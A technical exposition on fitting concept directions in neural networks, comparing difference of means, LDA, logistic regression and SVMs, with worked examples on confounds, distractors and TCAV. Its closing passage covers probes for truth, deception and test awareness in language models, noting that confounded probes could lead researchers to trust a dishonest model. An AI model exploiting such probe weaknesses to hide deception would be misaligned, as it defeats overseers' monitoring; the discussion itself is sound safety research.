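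The danger grows with the number of matched attributes. Urgent messages tend to be short, mention deadlines, use imperatives and contain exclamation marks. An analyst who matches on all four ends up comparing urgent messages that barely seem urgent with calm ones that seem hurried. Such texts are also rare, so the result applies to borderline cases of the concept rather than typical ones.

A reasonable rule is to match examples on attributes that could change without affecting whether people apply the concept. An urgent message about a flood would still be urgent if it were about a fire, so subject is safe to match. The deadline should stay unmatched if removing it would make people stop calling the message urgent. In borderline cases, it seems best to fit the direction with and without matching the attribute and report how much the two versions differ.

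### Narrow pairs

Perfectly matched pairs can still cover very little. Eight sentences about the weather may give a clean direction for mood in sentences about the weather, but that direction may not work for a letter of complaint. Matching controls what differs within each pair, but how widely the direction applies depends on what varies between pairs. Templates make matching easy but also make the pairs similar to one another, which can limit where the direction works.

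*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), a paper from the same project as Braun's thesis, compares seven prompt formats for each behaviour. Some end with the chosen answer, some begin with an instruction, and some show five worked examples first. All seven formats produced steering vectors that worked on average, but the vectors pointed in different directions.

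One explanation is that each vector combines the behaviour's effect with a trace of its format, and that the behaviour's effect, which all the vectors share, causes most of the steering. If so, averaging vectors from different formats should give a better estimate of the behaviour's direction. Suppose each format's trace is as long as the behaviour's effect and orthogonal to both that effect and the other traces. A vector from one format then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the behaviour's effect, and the average of all seven has a similarity of 0.94. The paper doesn't test this, and the traces may well overlap, since all seven formats ask two-choice questions.

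A language model can easily write varied pairs, so there is rarely a good reason to build them all on one template. An analyst can keep the subject, recipient and length the same within each pair and vary them between pairs. She can then leave out all the pairs of one kind, such as emails, and check whether a direction fitted on the rest still separates the positive and negative examples in the pairs she left out.

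## How the fitting method changes the direction

After building the positive and negative sets, an analyst still has to choose a rule for turning the two groups of activations into one vector, and common rules can give different results. For example, Venkatesh and Kurapath's two formality vectors pointed in quite different directions, although they came from the same pairs.

### The common fits

The simplest rule is the difference of means, **μ**₊ − **μ**₋, also known as the Pattern-CAV. FastCAV, a method that Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) introduced in *FastCAV*, looks different but gives the same direction. It takes the vector from the average of all the examples to the average of the positives. If a share π of the examples are positives, that vector is

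$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_{+} - \left[\pi\boldsymbol{\mu}_{+} + (1-\pi)\boldsymbol{\mu}_{-}\right] = (1-\pi)(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{+} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{-})$$

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix Σ:

$$\mathbf{v} = \Sigma^{-1}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{+} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{-})$$

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) multiplies the difference between the positive and negative means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. This matrix records how much each neuron varies among examples with the same label, and which neurons vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to neurons that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept, and uses correlated neurons to cancel each other's variation. If all the neurons vary equally and independently within each class, LDA gives the same direction as the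 difference of means.

Logistic regression chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable. A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two sets. With the usual penalty on large weights, both give a difference of *weighted* means:

$$\mathbf{v} \propto \sum_{i \in +} \alpha_i \mathbf{a}_i - \sum_{j \in -} \alpha_j \mathbf{a}_j$$

The weights α add up to the same total in each set. In logistic regression, an example's weight is the probability that the fitted classifier gives to the wrong label. In an SVM, only the examples on the edge of the margin or on the wrong side of it (the support vectors) have any weight. Both methods therefore depend most on the examples that are hard to classify, while the difference of means counts clear and borderline examples equally. A very strong penalty makes the logistic regression weights nearly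 equal, so the direction approaches the difference of means.

Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights may have no unique solution. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted directions for 148 kinds of object, with 50 positive and 50 negative images each. The activation space had so many dimensions that a flat boundary could separate the training images perfectly for every concept. Making the weights larger then always improves the fit, so the direction depends on the optimization algorithm, and two analysts who both report using logistic regression may get different directions. Stochastic gradient descent moves towards the widest-margin boundary, as an SVM does, while Adam ends up with noticeably different weights.

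Researchers with contrast pairs can also use the first principal component of the pair differences, which is the line along which the squared differences are largest on average.

### Filters and patterns

In a 2014 paper on measurements of brain activity, Haufe and colleagues explained why these methods give different results. They distinguished between a filter, which shows how to read a signal from a set of measurements, and a pattern, which shows how the signal appears in those measurements.

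One microphone in a kitchen picks up a person's voice and the hum of a fridge, and a second picks up only the hum. To recover the voice, a sound engineer subtracts the second recording from the first. The filter is (1, −1), so the second microphone has a large weight even though the voice never reaches it. The pattern, which describes how strongly the voice reaches each microphone, is (1, 0).

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied this distinction to concept directions. Let *t* be an example's label and **a** its activation. A filter comes from predicting the label from the activation, and a pattern from predicting the activation from the label:

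$$\text{filter:}\ \min_{\mathbf{v},\,b} \sum_i \left(t_i - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}_i - b\right)^2 \qquad \text{pattern:}\ \min_{\mathbf{v},\,\mathbf{b}} \sum_i \left\lVert \mathbf{a}_i - t_i\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{b} \right\rVert^2$$

A model that predicts the label from all the neurons together can give a neuron a large weight just because it helps to cancel another neuron's noise. Logistic regression, SVMs and LDA all work this way, and the weight vectors they produce are called filters. The other method uses the label to predict each neuron's activation separately. When there are only two labels, the resulting direction points along the difference of means.

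A filter is better for scoring new inputs, because its purpose is to separate positive from negative examples. Steering needs a pattern, because adding the vector to an activation should have the same effect as adding the concept to the input. TCAV also needs a pattern, because it measures how a prediction changes as the activation moves along the vector. However, the original version of TCAV uses the weights of a linear classifier, which are a filter.

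### A distractor in two neurons

A distractor is variation that is unrelated to the concept label but still affects a fitted classifier. The hum in the kitchen is one.

Suppose a concept raises the first of two neurons by 1 and has no effect on the second, so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each set, both neurons have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, perhaps because both respond to how bright the picture is. Brightness is equally common in both sets, so it cancels in the difference of means, which has a cosine of exactly 1 with the concept's effect. LDA gives

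$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cosine between (1, −0.8) and the concept's effect is 0.78. LDA subtracts 0.8 times the second neuron's activity because that activity indicates how much of the first neuron's activity comes from brightness. This reduces the variance of the scores within each set from 1 to 0.36, while the gap between the sets stays at 1. If the activations follow a normal distribution, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%. An analyst who chose the more accurate of the two directions would therefore pick the one further from the concept's effect.

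The difference matters when she uses the vector for something other than scoring. Steering with the LDA direction would also lower the second neuron's activation, which has nothing to do with the concept. If the score for some class depends only on that neuron, with a gradient of (0, 1), the concept has no effect on the class. But the LDA direction gives a sensitivity of −0.62, so TCAV would indicate that the concept lowers the class's score.

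Pahde and colleagues produced this error in a simulation with two neurons. They built a classifier that ignored the concept, then rotated the distractor. Sensitivity measured with the difference of means correctly stayed at zero, but sensitivity measured with an SVM's weights changed with the distractor's angle.

Pahde and colleagues also showed that filters depend on the neurons' scales. If a neuron's activations become ten times as large, unpenalised logistic regression makes the same predictions with a tenth of the weight on that neuron. Suppose a concept's effect and the fitted filter are both (1, 1). Multiplying the first neuron's activations by ten changes the effect to (10, 1) and the refitted filter to (0.1, 1), so their cosine similarity drops from 1 to 0.20. Putting the neurons on a common scale before fitting reduces this problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that researchers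 commonly skip this step.

### A confound in two neurons

The difference of means does worse with a confound, an unrelated attribute more common in one set than in the other. In the earlier example, stripes had an effect of (1, 0) and grass an effect of (0, 2). With grass in 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, the difference of means had a cosine of only 0.53 with the effect of stripes. Suppose each neuron also has a noise variance of 0.1.

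LDA also takes account of how the pictures vary within each set. Since some pictures in each set show grass and others don't, grass adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 2² = 0.36 to the variance of the second neuron, for a total of 0.46. Multiplying by the inverse covariance divides the first component of the mean difference, (1, 1.6), by 0.1 and the second by 0.46:

$$\left(\frac{1}{0.1},\ \frac{1.6}{0.46}\right) \approx (10,\ 3.5)$$

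The cosine with the effect of stripes is now 0.94. This improvement comes entirely from the counterexamples, which are the striped pictures without grass and the grassy pictures without stripes. With a cut-off midway between the two sets' average scores, and normally distributed noise, the difference of means recognises only 3% of striped pictures without grass, while LDA recognises 68%. Their overall accuracies are much closer, at 90% and 96%, because few pictures are of this kind.

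LDA needs enough counterexamples to do this. If grass appears in 99% of the positives and 1% of the negatives, its cosine falls to 0.58. At 100% and 0%, there are no counterexamples, and both methods give (1, 2), with a cosine of 0.45. No other fit can do better without outside information, because nothing in the data distinguishes stripes from grass. If the held-out pictures had the same confound, held-out accuracy would exceed 99.9%, the highest of any of these cases.

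The amount of noise also affects the direction. If the noise variance is 1 instead of 0.1, and the rates are again 90% and 10%, the cosine for LDA is only 0.65. The variation that grass adds is then small compared with the noise, so the covariance matrix makes LDA lower the weight of the second neuron only slightly.

### The first principal component of pair differences

Principal components depend on the size of the differences between positives and negatives but not their sign. The table adds this method to the two cases, with positives and negatives paired at random. Each entry is the cosine between the fitted direction and the concept's effect.

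| Fit | Distractor | Confound, 90% and 10% | Confound, 100% and 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| LDA | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| First principal component | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

In the distractor case, the first principal component is about (0.81, 0.59), so it leans towards the distractor, whereas LDA leans away from it. Closely matched pairs would help, because the difference between two equally bright pictures has no brightness component.

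Balancing an attribute across pairs cancels it out of the difference of means, but the attribute can still dominate a principal component. In the earlier example of two-choice questions with balanced answer letters, the pair differences were (1, 2) and (1, −2), so their mean, (1, 0), was exactly the behaviour's effect. But the average squared difference is 1 along the behaviour's axis and 4 along the letter's, so the first principal component is (0, 1), which represents only the answer letter.

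Standard software also subtracts the mean before it computes principal components. If every difference is positive minus negative, this removes the part that all the differences share, which is what the analyst wanted to find. Turning off this step or reversing the sign of a random half of the differences avoids the problem.

One advantage of the method is that swapped labels barely affect it. Even for Henry's mostly inverted exfiltration pairs, a principal component computed without centring would lie along the same line as with correct labels. The analyst would still need a few reliable examples to decide which end of the line represents exfiltration.

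### Testing against a known direction

In a real network, nobody knows a concept's true effect on the activations, so Pahde and colleagues created concepts whose effects they could measure. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma pictures in ISIC 2019, a collection of skin lesion images. In a dataset of hand X-rays, they brightened 20% of the images from one age group. They also generated ten classes of cartoon birds. The birds in each class shared one part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, and their other parts were random.

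For each picture, researchers computed the activation with and without the concept and treated the difference as the true direction. They measured the average cosine between these true directions and each fitted direction. In VGG16, an older image network, the difference-of-means direction had a higher average cosine than the SVM direction at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets, but the SVM was better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it. The two-neuron distractor case shows the same trade-off.

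Pahde and colleagues also used the bird pictures to test TCAV. Only one part identifies each class, so a network that classifies the birds correctly must rely on that part, and the TCAV score should be far from 0.5. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference of means gave the most extreme score possible. The filters gave less extreme scores, even though most of them were more than 90% accurate on new pictures. For ResNet18, all the methods gave the most extreme score. In that network, the sensitivity to a part was spread over the whole picture, which Pahde and colleagues think made noise less harmful.

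Their most practical test was to remove a bad habit from a network. The networks trained on the altered skin pictures had learned to treat a timestamp as a sign of melanoma. The researchers trained them further with a penalty on the squared sensitivity to the fitted timestamp direction, (∇*h* · **v**)². Next, they added a timestamp to every test picture and measured accuracy:

| Network | No correction | Best of four filters | Difference of means |
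|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet50 | 51% | 69% | 71% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 67% | 72% |
| Vision Transformer | 67% | 72% | 73% |

The gain was large for VGG16, moderate for EfficientNet-B0 and within the margin of error for the other two networks. On the brightened X-rays, the best filter matched the difference of means for EfficientNet-B0 and did slightly better for the Vision Transformer. The choice of method made almost no difference to accuracy when the artefact was real (the sticking plasters in some ISIC pictures), but the networks hardly depended on the plasters to begin with, so there was little to correct.

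These experiments support using the difference of means to move or penalise activations, at least in convolutional networks, but they don't test it against a serious confound. The researchers chose which pictures got a timestamp, so among melanoma pictures no other feature should correlate with having one. The birds' other parts were random. Most of the unrelated variation was therefore a distractor, and averaging works best in that case.

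### Why more data doesn't always help

Ordinary photographs have many confounds, since cars usually appear on roads and horses in fields. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used such photographs, with Broden's object labels and a ResNet50, and were less positive about the difference of means. They varied the number of positive images from 10 to 250, with an equal number of negatives. The difference of means was accurate even with small sets but didn't improve with more images, while logistic regression kept improving.

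The proposed explanation is that averaging limits the influence of any single counterexample. If a misleading feature appears in 99 of 100 positives, the one exception barely changes the mean, but a classifier can shift its boundary to accommodate it. More varied data contains more of these exceptions.

In the two-neuron confound, the difference of means converges on (1, 1.6) as the sets grow, so adding data from the same source won't bring it closer to (1, 0). A classifier does benefit from larger sets, because they contain more counterexamples. If 1% of striped pictures lack grass, a set of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing no counterexamples, while a set of 1,000 will contain about ten.

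Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that the directions for different concepts became more alike as the example sets grew with the difference of means, but not with logistic regression. This fits the same account. Sampling noise makes directions look unrelated, so averaging it away would reveal any confounds the concepts share, such as being outdoors. The shared-negative effect could produce a similar pattern if the concepts' negatives came from similar pictures, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

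The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Pahde and colleagues asked which method recovers the effect of a concept they added themselves, with few confounds. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues asked which method is unaffected by what naturally accompanies a concept. Confounds affect both the difference of means and a filter, but distractors affect only the filter.

Neither method is likely to remove confounds reliably. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the two methods usually gave quite similar directions for a concept, and that images generated to match those directions were hard to tell apart. Even the classifiers responded to roads and vegetation when the concept was "car". With 50 images per set, a classifier can classify each counterexample correctly using some accidental detail of that image, without learning to ignore the road.

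### How much the choice matters in large networks

Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with the SVM on a wider range of image networks. For each of Broden's 48 texture concepts, they took 60 concept images and drew 30 sets of 60 random images. In the seven networks for which the SVM finished within four days, the average cosine between the FastCAV and SVM directions ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Their accuracies were also close. FastCAV was more accurate in 44% of cases, the SVM was more accurate in 37%, and they tied in the rest.

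One reason for the similarity is that most examples become support vectors in a space with many dimensions, and an SVM that gives weight to nearly every example is close to a plain average. In a related test with 50 images per set, 52–88% of the concept images and 79–99.7% of the random images were support vectors, depending on the network.

The two methods differed in accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8% of the directions, and FastCAV was more often the better one. But in one layer of a vision transformer, the SVM was 95% accurate and FastCAV only 55%. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the two means lie close together compared with the spread of the activations. A large distractor could have this effect, since averaging can't cancel it the way a filter can.

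FastCAV and the SVM differed more consistently in speed and stability. FastCAV was 46 times faster on average. When the random images changed, its directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 to 0.83 with each other, compared with 0.22 to 0.45 for the SVM. For 16 medical signs in chest X-rays, FastCAV, an SVM and a sparse form of logistic regression were all 71–72% accurate, but FastCAV's directions were much more stable.

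LDA's success in the two-neuron confound is hard to repeat in a layer with many neurons. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet50 has 100,352 numbers per image, so its covariance matrix has about five billion distinct entries, and 120 images are far too few to estimate them. The estimated matrix has no inverse, so the software has to use an approximation. In the comparison by Schmalwasser and colleagues, LDA was less accurate than FastCAV in seven of eight networks. In the worst case, LDA reached 63% accuracy, against 97% for FastCAV, and its directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03 when the random images changed.

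The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to every variance before inverting the matrix, which moves the LDA direction towards the difference of means. In the two-neuron examples, λ = 1 raises its cosine with the concept direction from 0.78 to 0.93 in the distractor case, but lowers it from 0.94 to 0.64 in the confound case. No value of λ is best for both cases. Researchers often use held-out accuracy to choose such settings, but it measures how well a direction separates the examples, not how close it is to the concept.

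If an analyst can change the data, she can match the two sets on grass. Grass then becomes a distractor and cancels out of the difference of means. For steering or TCAV, it therefore seems best to match the sets first and then use the difference of means. If she can't match them, she can fit both a difference of means and a penalised classifier. A large angle between the two directions is a reason to look for strong variation within the sets, but she has to inspect the examples to find out whether it comes from a distractor or a confound.

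## Confounds, and how they differ from entangled concepts

A direction can respond to something other than the concept it is named after for several reasons, and the right fix depends on the reason. Matching the negatives removes a confound such as grass, but it doesn't correct mislabelled pictures. If the network represents stripes and grass in overlapping ways, even perfectly matched sets won't remove the overlap.

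### What makes an attribute a confound

An attribute confounds a direction if it isn't part of the concept, if it is more common in one example set than in the other, and if balancing the sets on it would change the direction. Grass met all three conditions when 90% of the striped pictures and 10% of the negatives showed it. Balancing the sets on grass changed the difference of means from (1, 1.6) to (1, 0).

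The table compares confounds with four things that an analyst could mistake for them.

| Cause | Example for "striped" | Effect of balancing the sets | What the analyst should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label errors | Some striped pictures are in the negative folder | None | Correct the labels or add examples |
| Distractor | Brightness varies equally in both sets | None, because they are already balanced | Use the difference of means for steering or TCAV |
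| Confound | Most striped pictures show grass | Removes it | Match the negatives |
| Part of the concept | Stripes have edges between light and dark | Removes something she wanted | Leave it unmatched |
| Entanglement | The network's responses to stripes and to grass overlap | The overlap stays | Measure the overlap and report it |

A labelling error can produce a confound, as it did when the annotator left out striped shirts. A distractor can also become a confound in a small sample. Brightness is a distractor in a large collection, but among ten pictures it may by chance be higher in one set.

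### Are wheels a confound for "car"?

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues examined which parts of a picture their "car" probes relied on. Ordinary probes often responded to the lower part of the car, including the wheels, and to the road underneath. Probes trained on outlines of the cars responded more to shiny metal across the whole body.

The road is clearly a confound, since a car in a showroom is still a car. Wheels are harder to classify. The researchers call a feature spuriously correlated with a concept if it helps to predict the concept but isn't causally necessary for it. Taken literally, this definition makes wheels spurious, because a car on bricks is still a car. But it would also still be a car without its doors, its windscreen or its shine, so testing each feature separately would leave almost nothing in the concept.

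It seems more sensible to count wheels as part of "car" and then check whether the direction represents cars or just wheels. An analyst can do this by scoring pictures of bicycles and lorries. If they score as high as cars, the direction represents wheels or vehicles in general. That is harmless if she only wants to separate street scenes from kitchens. If she needs to tell cars from other vehicles, she should use bicycles and lorries as negatives, which cancels most of the contribution from wheels.

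### Overlap inside the network

The difference between a confound and entanglement is easiest to see in the algebra. Let **u** be the effect of stripes on the activation and **w** the effect of grass, and let *z̄* be the share of pictures with grass in each set:

$$\text{confound:}\ \ \bar{z}^{\,+} \neq \bar{z}^{\,-} \qquad\qquad \text{entanglement:}\ \ \mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{w} \neq 0$$

The first condition concerns the examples, which the analyst chose. The second concerns the network, which she may have no power to change.

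In the earlier examples, grass had an effect of (0, 2), perpendicular to the effect of stripes, (1, 0). Suppose the effect of grass is instead (1.2, 1.6), which has the same length but a cosine of 0.6 with the effect of stripes. Perfectly balanced sets still give exactly the effect of stripes, (1, 0), as the direction. Along this direction, though, grass raises a picture's score by 1.2 and stripes by only 1, so a picture of an empty lawn scores higher than one of a striped shirt.

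The direction (0.8, −0.6) avoids this problem for scoring. It is perpendicular to the effect of grass, so stripes raise the score by 0.8 and grass doesn't change it. Linear discriminant analysis moves towards this direction if each set contains pictures with and without grass. The direction is less suitable for steering because it doesn't match the effect of stripes. If the effect of grass were (2, 0), no linear direction could respond to stripes and ignore grass.

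Such overlaps can arise during training. If two concepts always occur together in the training data, representing them separately wouldn't improve the network's predictions. A network may also have more concepts to represent than it has neurons, in which case some of their directions have to overlap slightly.

### Probes trained without the concept

Most objects have typical surroundings, which makes confounds likely. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried to train probes with the object left out, to find out how much ordinary probes depend on those surroundings.

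For each of their 148 kinds of object, they fitted an ordinary probe to a late layer of the ResNet50, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They ran this probe on more pictures without the object until it had wrongly flagged 50 of them. Then they fitted a second probe using these false positives as its positive examples, so the positive examples for the second "horse" probe were 50 pictures that supposedly contained no horse.

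On 100 new pictures with the object and 100 without, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second probes 74%. The two directions for the same object had a mean cosine of 0.62. By comparison, the ordinary directions for "sink" and "toilet" had a cosine of 0.44, and those for countertops and toilets, the most similar pair of different objects, had a cosine of 0.535. The researchers concluded that a significant part of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

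A probe can reach 74% accuracy without a single correct positive, which is a good reason to distrust accuracy as evidence that a direction represents the concept it is named after. But the cosine of 0.62 doesn't measure how confounded the ordinary directions are, because the procedure would produce a high cosine for other reasons too.

One reason is that both probes used the same 50 negatives, so the shared-negative effect raises the cosine. Its size depends on how much of each direction is sampling noise from those 50 pictures, which we can roughly estimate from Schmalwasser and colleagues' results. Their difference-of-means directions computed with different random images had an average cosine of 0.60 to 0.83, which implies that noise from the negatives made up 17–40% of a direction's squared length. Two directions of similar length that share their negatives also share this noise, which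 alone would give them a cosine of about 0.17 to 0.40. Those figures come from texture concepts and sets of 60 pictures, and the effect may well be larger for the logistic regression used here, since classifier directions changed more when the negatives changed.

The other reason is that the first probe selected the false positives, so they necessarily lie far along its direction. Suppose the probe's direction is right, with no confound, and the probe is only 81% accurate because the activations are noisy. If the noise is normally distributed and equal in all directions, pictures with the object lie on average 1.76 standard deviations further along the direction than pictures without it. The false positives lie on average 1.43 standard deviations further along than pictures without the object, and are average in every other direction. With enough pictures, a second probe fitted on the false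 positives would recover the first direction exactly, with a cosine of 1 and an accuracy of about 81%. The experiment would then seem to show that a correct direction was entirely spurious.

The 74% accuracy isn't independent evidence either. If the second direction has a cosine of 0.62 with the first and its remaining component doesn't help classification, the same assumptions predict an accuracy of about 71%.

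Giving the second probe new negatives would remove the noise it shares with the first. Repeating the procedure with a first probe fitted on shuffled labels would show how much similarity the selection produces by itself. The researchers report neither control. Their comparison with pairs such as sink and toilet doesn't replace these controls, because no probe selected the toilet pictures for resembling sinks.

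Some of the false positives may also be real examples that were mislabelled. Suppose 2% of the pictures labelled as lacking an object actually contain it. If a probe flags 81% of these and 19% of the others, 8% of its "false" positives will show the object.

The pictures are better evidence of confounding than the cosine. For "car", the false positives showed roads and buildings, and for "building" the sky seemed to matter. When the researchers subtracted the part of the ordinary "car" direction that it shared with the false-positive direction, roads and vegetation became much less prominent in the images generated to match it. Accuracy also fell sharply when they replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures.

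The false positives for "dog" were different because they suggested the probe relied on features of living animals. Being an animal is part of being a dog, so a probe that has learned from cats and horses has learned something about dogs, and subtracting the animal part would make the direction worse.

False positives are therefore useful to collect when building a dataset, but risky to use without inspecting them. A picture that does contain the object needs a new label. An empty road belongs in the negative set for "car". Whether a cat belongs in the negative set for "dog" depends on whether the direction has to distinguish dogs from cats.

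### Red triangles

Entanglement is hard to study in photographs because nobody knows how strongly a network should associate two concepts. Nicolson and colleagues therefore created Elements, a synthetic dataset where they could set the association. Each image shows four shapes. In the simple version, a shape is red, green or blue, has one of four outlines, and is solid, spotted or striped. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles".

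They trained small image networks on three versions of the data, then fitted 30 directions per concept, each with different random negatives:

| Training set | Red and triangles | Cosine between the "red" and "triangle" directions |
|---|---|---|
| First | Every combination is equally likely | No positive association |
| Second | Only triangles are red | Slightly positive |
| Third | Every triangle is red, and nothing else is | Close to the cosine between two "red" directions |

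They then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. In the network trained on the first set, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the network trained on the second set, "red" scored high as well. A researcher who didn't know how the classes were defined would have reported that the network uses red to identify the class.

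A slight overlap is enough to cause this error because TCAV uses only the sign of each change in the class score, not its size. Suppose the class score rises with triangles but doesn't depend on red. If the "red" direction points even slightly towards triangles, a small step along it raises the class score for every picture, and the TCAV score is 1.

The researchers think the network probably didn't use red, because 2,374 of the 5,000 test images contained striped triangles and the network classified all of them correctly. Their conclusion seems plausible, but the evidence isn't conclusive. In the second dataset red is a perfectly reliable sign of a triangle, so a network could give it some weight without making any mistakes. A striped red square, which the training data never contained, would be a better test.

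It is also unclear whether the overlap comes from the networks. Nicolson and colleagues call a concept vector entangled when it gives higher scores to examples of a second concept, which can happen because of the network or the examples. Their positive pictures for "red" contained four red shapes, with outlines and textures that occur in the relevant dataset. In the second dataset every red shape is a triangle, so the positives for "red" were apparently all triangles. The random negatives also contained squares, circles and plus signs, which makes shape a confound.

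This confound could explain the positive cosine without any overlap in the network. If every permitted combination of colour and outline is equally common, about a third of the shapes in the negatives are triangles. Suppose each colour and each outline has an effect of the same length, perpendicular to all the others. The differences of means for "red" and "triangle" would then have a cosine of about 0.82. A classifier's directions would probably have a lower cosine, because green and blue triangles among the negatives are counterexamples. In the third dataset, the red shapes are exactly the triangles, so the two directions would agree even in an untrained network.

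An analyst could easily settle the question with Elements by showing the network trained on the second dataset four equally large groups: red triangles, other red shapes, triangles in other colours, and everything else. The "red" direction is the average activation for the two red groups minus the average for the other two, and the "triangle" direction is the same difference between the triangle and non-triangle groups. Each attribute is balanced within the other, and the noise in the two directions is unrelated if the groups have similar spread, so the shared-negative effect disappears too. Any cosine between the directions that is clearly different from zero would then come from the network. The network has never seen a red square, so it might respond oddly, but an odd response would also be informative.

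The same ambiguity affects the *negative* cosines that the researchers found between colours. The researchers suggest that the network encodes the fact that a shape can't be both red and blue, so "red" also means "not blue". But random negatives would also produce negative cosines, just as a random mixture of three equal groups gave a cosine of −0.5. With *k* equally common colours, the same calculation gives −1/(*k* − 1), or −0.2 for six. The researchers did find weaker negative cosines in a version with six colours.

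Photographs rarely allow such a clean test. In a network trained on ImageNet, the direction for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for bicycles, roads and hedges, and many of the hedge pictures also showed a path or road. An analyst should first collect pictures of hedges in gardens and fields, refit the hedge direction and see whether the similarity falls. If it persists with balanced sets, more pictures of hedges won't help. She can try another layer, or report that the network's sensitivity to hedges may partly be sensitivity to roads. Someone who controls the network's training data can also add examples that break the association.

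### A probe under favourable conditions

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe's direction can represent more than its intended concept, even when the example sets are balanced and the network doesn't entangle concepts. They were studying ways to remove an unwanted concept, such as gender, from a text classifier. A common method fits a linear probe for gender, projects its direction out of the activations, and repeats this with new probes. The method works only if each probe's direction represents gender and nothing else.

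Their proof makes these assumptions:

- The activations are fixed, and the network stores the concept and everything else in separate neurons, so there is no entanglement.
- The concept's own neurons separate the two labels perfectly, so the probe can't gain accuracy by using other neurons.
- Among the examples closest to the boundary of a clean probe, the other neurons also separate the labels.
- The boundary passes through the origin, and the training method looks for the widest margin, as an SVM does.

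Under these conditions, the fitted probe always gives some weight to the other neurons. Tilting a clean probe slightly towards them moves the examples closest to the boundary further away from it, because the other neurons point towards the correct side for those examples. The remaining examples may move closer, but they start far enough away that a slight tilt doesn't reduce the margin. The tilted probe therefore has a wider margin, so training favours it over the clean one.

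A small example shows how little correlation this takes. Let the first neuron represent gender and the second profession. Half of the men have the activation (1, 0.5) and half have (3, −0.5). The women have the same values with the signs reversed. Profession averages zero in both groups, so the sets are balanced and the difference of means points exactly along the gender direction. The widest-margin probe points along (1, 0.5), because the examples at (3, −0.5) are too far from the boundary to affect it. Its cosine with the gender direction is 0.89.

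Projecting out this tilted direction to remove gender makes a classifier that had relied only on profession depend on gender as well. Suppose a man and a woman both have a profession value of 0.3, and their gender values are 1 and −1. Before the projection, the classifier gives them the same answer. Afterward, his profession value is −0.16 and hers is 0.64, so the classifier gives them opposite answers.

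Kumar and colleagues then tested the removal method on real text without imposing these assumptions. They started with classifiers trained not to use the concept, so a good method should have left them unchanged. In one task, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of words like "never" and "nobody". After repeated removal, the classifier did no better than guessing whenever the task label and the concept label were correlated. On two sets of tweets, with gender and race as the concepts, accuracy fell below 60% when the labels were correlated.

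They also built synthetic sentences in which they could directly change the unwanted concept, length. Accuracy eventually fell to 50% even when length and the task were uncorrelated. Each round removes another direction, so enough rounds will remove almost any information, and the final accuracy is weak evidence about the first probe. The results from earlier rounds are more convincing. Accuracy fell faster when length and the task were more strongly correlated, and when their labels agreed in 80% of cases, the classifier had become *more* sensitive to length by the time its accuracy started to drop.

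The theorem has limits as a criticism of concept directions. It proves only that the unwanted weight isn't zero, and the weight may be tiny. In the example, changing the profession value from 0.5 to 0.05 in the borderline cases, and from −0.5 to −0.05 in the others, raises the probe's cosine with gender to 0.999. The third assumption is also met almost automatically when a layer has far more neurons than there are examples, because unrelated neurons can then separate nearly any set of labels. For 100 pictures in a layer of 100,352 numbers, some unwanted weight is practically certain even without a confound. The proof also doesn't cover the difference of means.

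Someone who fits a classifier has reason to check more than the overall balance of the sets. She can list the examples closest to the boundary and see whether profession still predicts gender among them. If it does, she needs more borderline examples in which the two disagree, since adding examples far from the boundary won't move it. Kumar and colleagues suggest using edited pairs, but acknowledge that the result depends on how varied the edits are and whether they cover every aspect of the concept.

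## Confounded directions in language models: truth, deception and test awareness

A "striped" direction that partly represents grass does little harm. But safety researchers also fit directions for "true", "deceptive" and "being tested" to find out whether a language model is lying or behaves differently during an evaluation, and a confound in one of these directions could lead them to trust a dishonest model. These concepts are also harder to isolate than stripes, because telling a model to deceive changes its instructions as well as its intent.

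### True statements and matching names

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simple true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", as positives and simple false ones as negatives. They concluded that large enough language models represent truth linearly, and that a difference of means identified the truth direction better than other linear probes did.

In a set of true and false sentences about which country a city is in, the sentences share one form, so grammar can't separate the true from the false. But the city is paired with its own country in every true sentence and with another country in every false one. A direction fitted to this set could therefore represent whether the two names belong together. No sentence in the set has this property without being true, or is true without having it, so no fitting method can separate the two.

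Negated statements separate truth from whether the names match, because "The city of Paris is not in France" names a city and its country but is false. Levinstein and Herrmann tried such statements on classifiers that Azaria and Mitchell had trained in 2023, and the classifiers failed on them.

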